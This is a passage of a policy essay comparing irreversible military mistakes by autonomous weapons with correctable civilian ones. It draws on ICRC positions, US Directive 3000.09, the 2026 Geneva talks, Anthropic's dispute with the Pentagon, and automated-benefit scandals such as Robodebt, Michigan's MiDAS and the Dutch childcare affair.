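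The proposed rules for autonomous weapons depend on whether users can predict what a weapon will do, what kind of target it attacks, and how much control people keep over it. All three affect how many mistakes there will be and whether anyone can stop one, but they don't address what happens to the victim of a mistake.

### The Red Cross position

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and monitors how armies apply them, called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons it wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

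The ICRC gives its reasons in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The victims might be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier's legal status can change as quickly as he can drop his rifle, and a weapon activated an hour earlier would have to detect the change.

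The same concern leads the ICRC to distinguish objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, from objects that are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon, so the ICRC would not allow an autonomous weapon to be set to target buses.

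Both restrictions limit autonomous weapons to targets whose status is unlikely to change between activation and attack. This prevents some of the errors that a person would otherwise have to catch in a final check.

The ICRC's rules would let an autonomous weapon sink a warship with two hundred sailors aboard but not shoot a single soldier on the shore, although the sailors' deaths would be just as final. The rules treat the two cases differently because an attack on a person is more likely to hit someone the law protects, and because the ICRC objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's sensor data determine that a particular person will die. They don't depend on whether the harm is reversible.

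### Prediction in place of correction

An agency that pays benefits can start using software without knowing exactly where it will go wrong, because claimants will complain and staff can repay them. An army that learned about its mistakes this way would kill people, so it has to do most of the checking on a weapon before launch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts in Geneva, would have prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". Anticipating and limiting are separate safeguards, and the formula for unrepaired harm shows why both are useful. Remedies restore almost nothing after a death, and if nobody can reach the weapon after launch, the share of errors stopped in time (*s*) is zero. The number of wrongful attacks then depends only on the error rate (*e*) and on how many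 attacks the weapon makes.

Suppose a weapon can make up to ten attacks per mission. If tests in similar conditions put its error rate between 1 and 3 percent, a commander can expect at most one wrongful attack in every three to ten missions, and she can weigh that against the mission's value. If the error rate could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, she might cause three wrongful attacks in a single mission, and she has no sound basis for deciding whether to use the weapon. The limit still caps wrongful attacks at ten per mission even if the predicted error rate is wrong, which is a good reason to have one.

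A predictable weapon can still be inaccurate. A weapon that attacks the wrong target in one case out of five, test after test, is highly predictable, so other rules have to exclude it, chiefly the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Prediction also usually yields an error rate, so it can only partly replace the correction of individual mistakes. A commander may know that two attacks in a hundred will be wrong without knowing which two. That knowledge can persuade her not to use the weapon, which reduces the number of errors. Once she has launched it, however, the knowledge neither protects the people it wrongly selects nor gives anyone a way to challenge the error.

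The ICRC also asks that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable. These qualities help mainly after an attack, when investigators need to work out why the weapon struck what it did. Without them, an army may know that its weapon killed the wrong person but not know what to fix.

### Directive 3000.09 and existing law

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version of Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, requires designers to let a weapon's users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

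It does require realistic testing. Testers must establish that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for instructions. For weapons that use artificial intelligence, designers must also provide a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

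The duty to end an engagement comes closest to correctability, but it covers a narrow class of errors. It applies when a weapon has strayed outside its area or run past its time limit. A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier within those limits would continue its attack. The power to deactivate could save the farmer only if someone was watching and noticed the mistake.

In international talks, American diplomats oppose a more specific standard. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out their reasons. The diplomats argue that the laws of war already require human judgement where it matters, for instance in telling civilians from combatants, and that a fixed standard would restrict American forces fighting enemies who ignore it. They also argue that commanders and operators remain accountable for what their weapons do, because nobody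 can transfer responsibility to a machine. In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The Americans also argue that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may have only seconds to act, while a munition that circles over a city looking for a target leaves more time and puts more civilians at risk. They are right, but this supports setting different requirements for different risks, much as Canada does for benefits and deportations. Mako and Al-Thani reach a similar view, and think the American standard will last only if the department adds safeguards such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. Otherwise it may become "more formal than substantive", as they believe happened to human review in Gaza.

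Existing law contains one duty relevant to correcting errors. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty presupposes that somebody can notice the mistake and stop the attack. If an army launches a weapon that nobody watches and nobody can recall, the mistake may never become apparent to anyone in time. A lawyer could argue that the protocol therefore implies a duty to keep watch and keep a means of stopping the weapon, but a state can reject that interpretation. An explicit rule on deactivation would settle whether states have this duty.

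### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and already sold software to the department, refused to allow its software to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on access for "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He said today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for this purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also argued that without proper oversight the weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement that trained soldiers do. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable.

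He therefore objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they were not reliable enough, and secondarily because oversight was missing. He did not argue that, because death is irreversible, a machine may never decide to kill. Like Heller's test, his position could change with the evidence, and his objection would lapse if the systems became reliable enough and the oversight existed.

Amodei objected to mass surveillance for a different reason. He considered it incompatible with democratic values, because AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. More accurate software would make this worse, and correcting errors would not fix it, since most of the harm comes from accurate records. He objected more firmly to the surveillance than to the weapons, though someone who believes that mistakes in civilian uses are the tolerable kind might have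 expected the opposite.

On 26 February, before Amodei published his statement, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he would not let a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Judging by their stated intentions, the two sides disagreed less about which weapons to use than about who should set the limit. Parnell had a point, because voters can't remove a chief executive, but a developer may know better than its customer how its model fails, and a buyer in a hurry has reason to discount the developer's warnings.

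The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department that, according to the Lieber Institute, referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Directive 3000.09 lets the department decide what level of human judgement is appropriate, so a contract that relies on that policy also lets the department decide when a system is reliable enough.

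### The expert group's text of September 2026

Meanwhile the expert group in Geneva had spent three years on what its mandate called "elements of an instrument". It adopted its report by consensus on Saturday 5 September 2026. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suspended the meeting and stopped the clock to allow more time for negotiation.

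In den Bosch summarised the outcome the following week at a meeting recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The outcome text defines lethal autonomous weapons and confirms that the laws of war apply to them. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and specifies how people are to exercise both. It lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that users must be able to understand the weapon's likely effects. It also contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

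The document is not binding. Türkiye had explained how it interpreted the text in the last hours of the talks, according to another United Nations transcript. It said it would conduct legal reviews of new weapons only as far as its own obligations required. It also read the references to control and human judgement as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant human control over a weapon.

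Negotiators removed a good deal from earlier drafts before reaching consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The table compares the earlier drafts with the outcome.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Required | References removed |
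| Applicable law | International law, including human rights law | The laws of war only |
| Design and development | Included | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders must have regard to them | Reference removed |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States must refrain | Paragraph removed |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Restriction removed |

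Losing the word "predictability" may matter less than it seems, because the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit appears to remain, and it covers much of what the word did. The loss of traceability is more serious, because system repair depends on it and In den Bosch's summary contains no obvious replacement.

The provision on deactivation was the most relevant to stopping a mistake. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the last week of talks, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep it, along with limits on the number of attacks and a rule that only a human may change a weapon's target or mission. The organisation does not list deactivation among the later cuts. But even the December 2025 draft left a gap, because it let states choose between ensuring that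 they could deactivate a weapon in time and building in a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. A submarine that switches itself off after 24 hours would satisfy the second option. That would limit how many people it could wrongly kill, but nobody could call it off during those 24 hours to save a particular person.

The December draft would also have required states to have effective internal procedures for investigating, reporting and acting on possible violations of the laws of war. It contained no duty to tell victims' families what had happened or to compensate them. So even before the cuts, the experts had dealt with prevention, interruption and system repair but left remedy to other law. This gap has attracted much less attention than the wording on human control.

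### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument halfway through the conference, up from 76 in early September (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument.

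But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate". The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, as the Associated Press put it in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In 2028 the group will recommend whether that instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

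Supporters of a treaty give several reasons. Austria wants legal clarity and fears that differing national interpretations will undermine the law. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) ties accountability to control, because it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a weapon they could not meaningfully direct. The ICRC worries that once weapons that target people exist, armed groups and criminals will acquire them too.

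Russia sees no convincing argument for imposing additional restrictions on autonomous weapons in advance. It expects them to reduce some of the harm of war and thinks each state should choose its own form of human control. The UN General Assembly also recognised in resolution 80/57 that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Supporters of restrictions want to act while the weapons are still scarce enough to restrict, and opponents want to wait until someone has shown what harm they do. Waiting is less risky when a state can easily withdraw a bad weapon, but armies seldom give up a weapon they have built their plans around. The case for early rules is therefore strong, at least for modest ones such as keeping records and being able to recall a weapon. These rules would be little burden to an army if its weapons turned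 out to be as accurate as their defenders hope.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention. In 1997, states frustrated with its rules on landmines agreed a separate ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. These countries might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would then mostly bind states that were never likely to cause many of the wrongful deaths.

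### Targeting software and police weapons

Neither the September text nor the new mandate deals with software that only proposes targets. Under the Geneva definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the definition excludes a weapon that attacks an enemy formation its users have picked out, but includes one that searches for a whole category of targets. Lavender only proposes people for attack, so it falls outside the definition however little time an officer spends approving each name.

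This boundary makes some sense, because the officer already has legal duties and a definition that covered all software that informs an attack might include maps and weather forecasts. Oddly, though, it would require special limits on the use of a missile that finds enemy radars by itself but none on a program that proposed 37,000 people for attack.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, thinks targeting software deserves as much concern as those weapons. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) points out that the faster such systems work, the harder it is for people to notice errors and change course. She reports that the United States aims to be able to carry out a thousand strikes in an hour. She calls for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and clear human responsibility for every targeting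 decision. Only the second demand would apply to a system like Lavender, and a named officer who approves a target every 20 seconds might meet it without correcting any errors.

Anthropic drew the line in much the same place as the diplomats. In his statement, Amodei mentioned intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses the company already supported. A model too unreliable to fire a weapon may also be too unreliable to suggest targets, unless the person who receives the suggestion has the time and information to check it.

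Policing also falls outside the Geneva rules, because the convention applies to armed conflict. States discussed police use of autonomous weapons at a General Assembly meeting in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). But the September text refers only to the laws of war, and the new mandate concerns how those laws apply. If anti-personnel weapons are developed for armies, the ICRC expects that they could end up with police forces. It thinks this would probably violate human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary.

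Police officers can usually arrest a suspect and release him if they have the wrong man, an option that soldiers under fire lack. Yost's rule that judges should choose the penalty that someone can still correct would therefore fit an armed police robot much better than a battlefield weapon. The rule would forbid the robot to shoot anyone officers could safely arrest.

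## The argument that civilian remedies often fail too

Critics of the contrast between civilian and military mistakes accept that civilian institutions can reverse many of their decisions, but argue that these institutions often don't, or do so too late to help. A right of appeal is useless to someone who never hears of the decision, or who wins an appeal that officials then ignore. These critics judge an institution by whether it corrects its mistakes in time, and consider a legal procedure for doing so weak evidence that it does.

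Delay can leave much more harm unrepaired, even when an agency finds just as many errors and returns just as much money. Suppose an agency eventually detects 80 percent of its errors. If it repays people within a month, and this repairs 90 percent of the harm from the detected errors, 28 percent of the total harm remains by the formula for unrepaired harm. If it repays them after five years, when some have lost their homes and the same sum repairs only 30 percent of that harm, 76 percent of the total remains.

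### Hearings that could not find the error

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron gave an early version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She observed that American agencies were letting software decide who received benefits, who could board a plane and who owed child support, while relying on hearings designed for human decisions.

Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a trial of only twenty days in a few counties. Programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule applied income limits that no law contained, which denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer. The state took about two years to fix that rule, although a newspaper had reported the problem. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent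 before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent.

Citron describes a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the software doesn't classify her as homeless. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives. No law required anyone to ask whether she was a "beggar", but the question appeared on screen, and the answer may also have affected the result. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so she couldn't tell a hearing officer what had gone wrong, and the officer would probably trust the computer.

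An expert could have worked out the cause, but American courts would seldom have required one. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost of a more thorough procedure. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to find out why software refused someone $3,000 in benefits. A court considering this case alone will decide the expert costs too much. But if the expert finds a faulty rule that has cost a thousand people the same amount, programmers can fix it for all of them at once, and the inquiry is worth $3 million. Citron concludes that courts applying the test count the whole cost of such an inquiry but only a tiny fraction of its benefit.

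Correction could be slow even for someone who knew what was wrong and had a lawyer. A federal system for tracing parents who owed child support matched the wrong man to a debt of $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a district attorney of the mistake.

Citron thought automation could eliminate persistent human errors, but she wanted agencies to keep audit trails, test their software on difficult cases written by independent experts, and make hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. Several governments have since made, on a much larger scale, the mistakes she warned about.

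### Debts that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, explains the scheme's simple but faulty rule. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.

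Suppose a man had no income for the first half of a year and lived on benefits, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the second half. The software would average his pay over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then attribute A$13,000 of earnings to the months he spent on benefits, and his truthful reports of zero income would look false.

He then had to explain the discrepancy. If he didn't, the department treated his silence as confirmation and recorded a debt, which it could take from his benefits, his tax refund or his bank account. Robodebt thus shifted the burden of proof, which normally falls on the creditor, to the person accused of owing money. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability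 or distress.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt decision that rested only on averaging was wrong in the sense that it had no proper legal basis. But some of these people did owe money, and in some cases a proper recalculation produced a debt at least as large as the sum the government had collected.

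Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the word "averaging" and included a claim that the way of calculating payments would not change. The scheme continued for about five years after the first warning. A royal commission later found that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

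Some people challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed government decisions independently, repeatedly rejected averaging. But the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the royal commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times. Officials didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A successful challenge could help one person while the department kept making the same mistake about thousands of others.

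The state's other safeguards also failed. The royal commission found that the ombudsman, whose job includes investigating such complaints, had issued a report based on deception involving the Department of Social Services. The minister responsible had used that report to defend the scheme.

The government began correcting its mistakes only after people took it to court. In 2020 it reduced the averaged debts to zero, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The government also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for some of those affected.

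But the royal commission then heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many of the documents it made public had never reached the claimants' lawyers. These documents supported allegations that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement. Without the commission, the government would probably have kept most of the money it now has to pay.

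The new payments again depend on victims taking action, because only those who registered can receive one. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000, though some of the rest may have been ineligible or uninterested. One objector pointed out that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, since the first settlement hadn't required it. Another objected that claimants must prove psychiatric harm from a time when many couldn't afford a doctor, so they lack the records they need.

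Those who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Anyone seeking more must undergo an individual assessment, and payments for psychiatric illness are capped at A$50,000. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, by which time some people will have waited up to thirteen years.

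Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt, and according to news reports, some people took their own lives. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died, and it lets an estate recover reasonable funeral costs. These remedies are for survivors, much like those an army can offer a family after a wrongful strike.

### Accusations that did not reach the accused

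Michigan's process was weakest in how it notified claimants. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Claimants later said in court that the software compared their records with their employers' for differences, sent them a questionnaire, and could find them guilty of fraud by default if they didn't answer in time.

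Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither a discrepancy nor a failure to reply proves one. An employer may have reported the wrong dates, and a claimant who has found work may have stopped checking messages from the agency. The state auditor found that the agency failed in 2014 to give the accused proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An audit in April 2016 found that the agency also needed to explain its accusations better, according to the local broadcaster FOX 17 (2016).

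In Michigan, people who ignored a notice could face penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. Many people owed tens of thousands of dollars, and the agency took money from their wages and tax refunds. Records described in Government Technology indicate that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the software decide without human intervention.

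The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings in them were wrong. A fuller review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. By August 2017 the agency had reversed about 44,000 of these cases, and prosecutors had dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). A reversal cancelled the finding of fraud, but some of these people may still have been overpaid benefits.

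The agency refunded $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed case, although many of the accused may have paid nothing. In 2022 the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle with claimants who had sued. A refund does not give someone back the flat they lost because the agency was taking part of their wages.

Michigan kept the software and required an employee to verify each finding of fraud. In 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace an "antiquated" system from that governor's time, presumably MiDAS (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*). So the state spent years working around a system it might have repaired or replaced much sooner.

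### A harsh rule that the courts upheld

Dutch parents who use childcare can reclaim part of the cost from the state. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office stopped many parents' payments and ordered them to return everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). For example, a mother who had received €10,000 in benefit and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the costs could have had to repay all of it. Under a proportionate rule, she might have owed a few hundred euros.

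NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the affair to an algorithm that the tax office used to look for fraud, but this explanation is incomplete. The algorithm could wrongly pick out a parent for investigation, but parents had to repay everything because of how officials and judges read the law. The tax office also admitted that it had scrutinized 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality. A more accurate algorithm would have sent fewer innocent parents into this process, but would have done little for a parent who had made a small mistake.

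Parents could appeal here too, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. While the judges agreed with the officials, an appeal could correct a misapplication of the rule but couldn't protect parents from the rule itself. The rule remained in place for about two years after the national ombudsman publicly criticised the tax office's treatment of parents in 2017, even though the broadcaster RTL brought the affair to wider attention in 2018.

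The government had promised compensation by the time it fell over the affair in 2021, expecting a few thousand victims. By the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward (Dutch News, 2024). Of these, 44,000 were eventually compensated, but an investigation by the newspaper NRC suggests that the office responsible made errors of its own. NRC's sources say that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

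Those 20,000 had qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their payments without sending a letter first. Records of such letters existed, but politicians and senior officials reportedly prevented claims staff from using them, for fear that the public would accuse the government of treating parents unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but said that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

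If the figure is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who weren't entitled to it. Erring in the parents' favour was reasonable after years of disbelieving them, since a wrong payment did much less harm than refusing a real victim a second time. That justified giving parents the benefit of the doubt when the records were unclear, but it didn't justify ignoring the records. The uncertainty also makes it hard to say how many of the original decisions were wrong, since the number of people compensated is not a reliable measure.

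Real victims, meanwhile, had to wait for compensation, and the office responsible missed so many deadlines that its fines reached €44 million, according to NL Times. The forecast cost of the whole operation rose to €11.7 billion. In January 2025 a committee warned that full redress could take 15 to 20 years unless the government intervened (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025). At that pace, a parent who lost her benefit in 2010 might not receive her final payment until her children had left home.

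By early 2024 the state had also taken over or cancelled €887 million in parents' debts and arrears. But marriages had broken up, families had lost their homes, and social workers had taken more than 1,600 children away from parents caught up in the affair. Other problems may have led to some of these removals, but debt and being labelled fraudsters probably made those families' situations worse.

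In September 2023 the Dutch government wrote to affected parents to offer them free legal aid and help from a support team, according to its *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023). A child whom social workers took away at the age of five in 2010 would have been eighteen by then, and no court could restore the childhood years she had lost with her parents. The basic payment of €30,000 also fits poorly with what some families lost. Each household receives it only once and former partners are excluded, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, so a couple whom the affair drove apart received one payment between them.

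### What appeals reveal about errors

Appeals are often the only corrections that anyone counts, but they can't reliably show how often a system is wrong. In 2023, for example, patients and doctors appealed only about 12 percent of refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people, according to figures that the insurers report to the federal government. About 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, at least in part.

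For every 1,000 refusals, these figures imply 120 appeals, of which 96 succeeded. Nobody re-examined the other 880 refusals. The insurers were wrong 96 times if all of those were correct and 976 times if none were, so the error rate across all refusals need not be 80 percent. More generally, if *a* is the share of decisions that people appeal and *w* is the share of appeals that they win, the error rate lies between *a* × *w* and *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*), assuming that appeals are decided correctly. This range widens as fewer people appeal.

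Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the true error rate. But very sick patients may give up even when their case is strong. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, so the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable given the information it had. These figures also do not measure the accuracy of software, because people make many of the refusals.

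Michigan is an unusual case because the agency also examined decisions that nobody had appealed:

| Findings of fraud in Michigan | Share reversed or found wrong |
|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed | 92% |
| Findings by the computer system in the first state review | 93% |
| Cases from 2013 to 2015 that the agency reviewed in early 2017 | 47.5% |
| Unappealed findings in the completed review | About 70% |

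The first figure comes from the state auditor, and the third from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The groups cover different cases and partly different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison. Assuming that the unappealed findings were wrong as often as the appealed ones would have overestimated the errors. But treating a failure to appeal as acceptance would have been much less accurate, because it would have counted about 44,000 reversed findings as correct.

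The 93 percent error rate applies to determinations made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). Employees presumably had some part in many of the cases that the agency reviewed later. If so, their involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, but almost half of the findings were still wrong. An agency that wants to know its error rate should therefore recheck a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody has challenged.

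### The reply that these errors came to light

A defender of the contrast can answer that all these errors came to light, that courts or reviewers eventually rejected them, and that the governments paid much of the money back. Australia's government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion. That loss gives ministers a reason to check the legality of the next scheme.

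Most of the victims were also alive to contest the decisions, even when the remedies worked badly. They could read a letter, insist they had never earned the money, hire a lawyer and testify to a royal commission. In 2024, two members of the original Australian class action asked to reopen the first settlement, and their case led to the second. Relatives can do some of this for a person an army has killed, but they may not know why the army chose him, and he can't tell them what it got wrong.

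These cases don't show that civilian errors usually come to light, because they became famous partly by affecting tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Citron thought Colorado's faulty rules might have stayed hidden if they had done less damage. A rule that wrongly took A$200 from each of 400 people would probably not lead to a royal commission, and perhaps none of them would find it worthwhile to sue.

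The critics have a similar problem because they have picked some of the worst benefits scandals in recent history. These cases show that civilian remedies can fail for years in wealthy democracies, but not that they usually do. To show that, someone would have to follow a representative sample of wrong decisions and record how many the agency corrected, how long it took, and what the people affected had lost by then. Canada's employment insurance program may be more typical than Robodebt. Its errors are smaller and less likely to ruin anyone, but they may be harder to notice.

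The cases do show that the possibility of reversal shouldn't count for much by itself. An agency that claims its errors are correctable should have to show how quickly it corrects them. Several of the failures have fairly obvious fixes. An agency could stop collecting a disputed debt until someone has heard the dispute, and try again when a letter goes unanswered. When a tribunal rejects a method, the agency could stop using the method in every similar case until it has appealed or made changes. The royal commission recommended something close to this, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the department's attention.

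No comparable reform could bring back a person whom an army has wrongly killed, so civilian and military mistakes still differ. But some civilian harms are irreversible too. The Australian government could cancel a debt at any time, but this couldn't help the person who supposedly owed it if they had already died.

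## Which mistakes can be undone in crowd monitoring and searches for missing people

Some mistakes in crowd monitoring and searches for missing people cannot be undone, even though both are common examples of automation whose mistakes someone can correct. Neither involves a decision to kill, but police and festival organisers use both partly to keep people alive. If the software overlooks a lost man with dementia or a crush forming at a gate, people can die, just as they can in a wrongful strike.

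In both uses, the software can raise a false alarm or miss something it should have caught. The table sorts examples by whether anyone can undo the harm.

| Use | Error | Harm that officials can largely undo | Harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing people | False match | An officer visits the wrong person, sees the mistake and leaves | Police call off the search for someone who then dies |
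| Finding missing people | Missed match | Another camera finds her the same evening | She dies before anyone finds her |
| Warning of dangerous density | False warning | Stewards close a gate for ten minutes | The closure diverts people into a narrow street, where a crush kills some of them |
| Warning of dangerous density | Missed warning | An officer notices the jam and opens a barrier | People die in the crush |
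| Identifying people in a crowd | False match | Officers stop the wrong man for five minutes | He spends weeks in jail |
| Identifying people in a crowd | Missed match | Police arrest the wanted man a week later | He kills someone in the meantime |

All four kinds of error occur in both crowd monitoring and searches for missing people. The claim that these mistakes can be corrected is most plausible for false matches that end in a short conversation.

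### Delhi's search for missing children

In April 2018 the Delhi police tested face-matching software on 45,000 children living in children's homes. NewsMobile reports that the software recognised 2,930 of them as missing children within four days. This use of the technology is promising because the children are alive, their families are looking for them, and there are too many photographs to compare by hand.

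Later results were much worse. The same year, the police told the Delhi High Court that the software was only 2 percent accurate and that this was "not good", according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. In January 2019 the judges called it "unacceptable" that the software had not helped solve any missing-child cases. More than 5,000 children who had disappeared from the city in the previous three years were still missing, as Business Standard's *Unacceptable that facial recognition software was not helpful in missing kids cases* (2019) reports. By that August the accuracy had fallen below 1 percent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020).

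The software recognised 2,930 children but solved no cases, perhaps because nobody had yet confirmed the matches it suggested, or because the children's families had reported them missing outside Delhi. Either way, the number of children who went home would be a better measure of success than the number recognised.

The 2 percent figure is ambiguous too. If it means 2 percent of the suggested matches were right, officers had to check 49 wrong children for every right one, and such errors waste time and raise parents' hopes. If it means the software found 2 percent of the children it was looking for, it missed 98 in every 100, leaving them lost.

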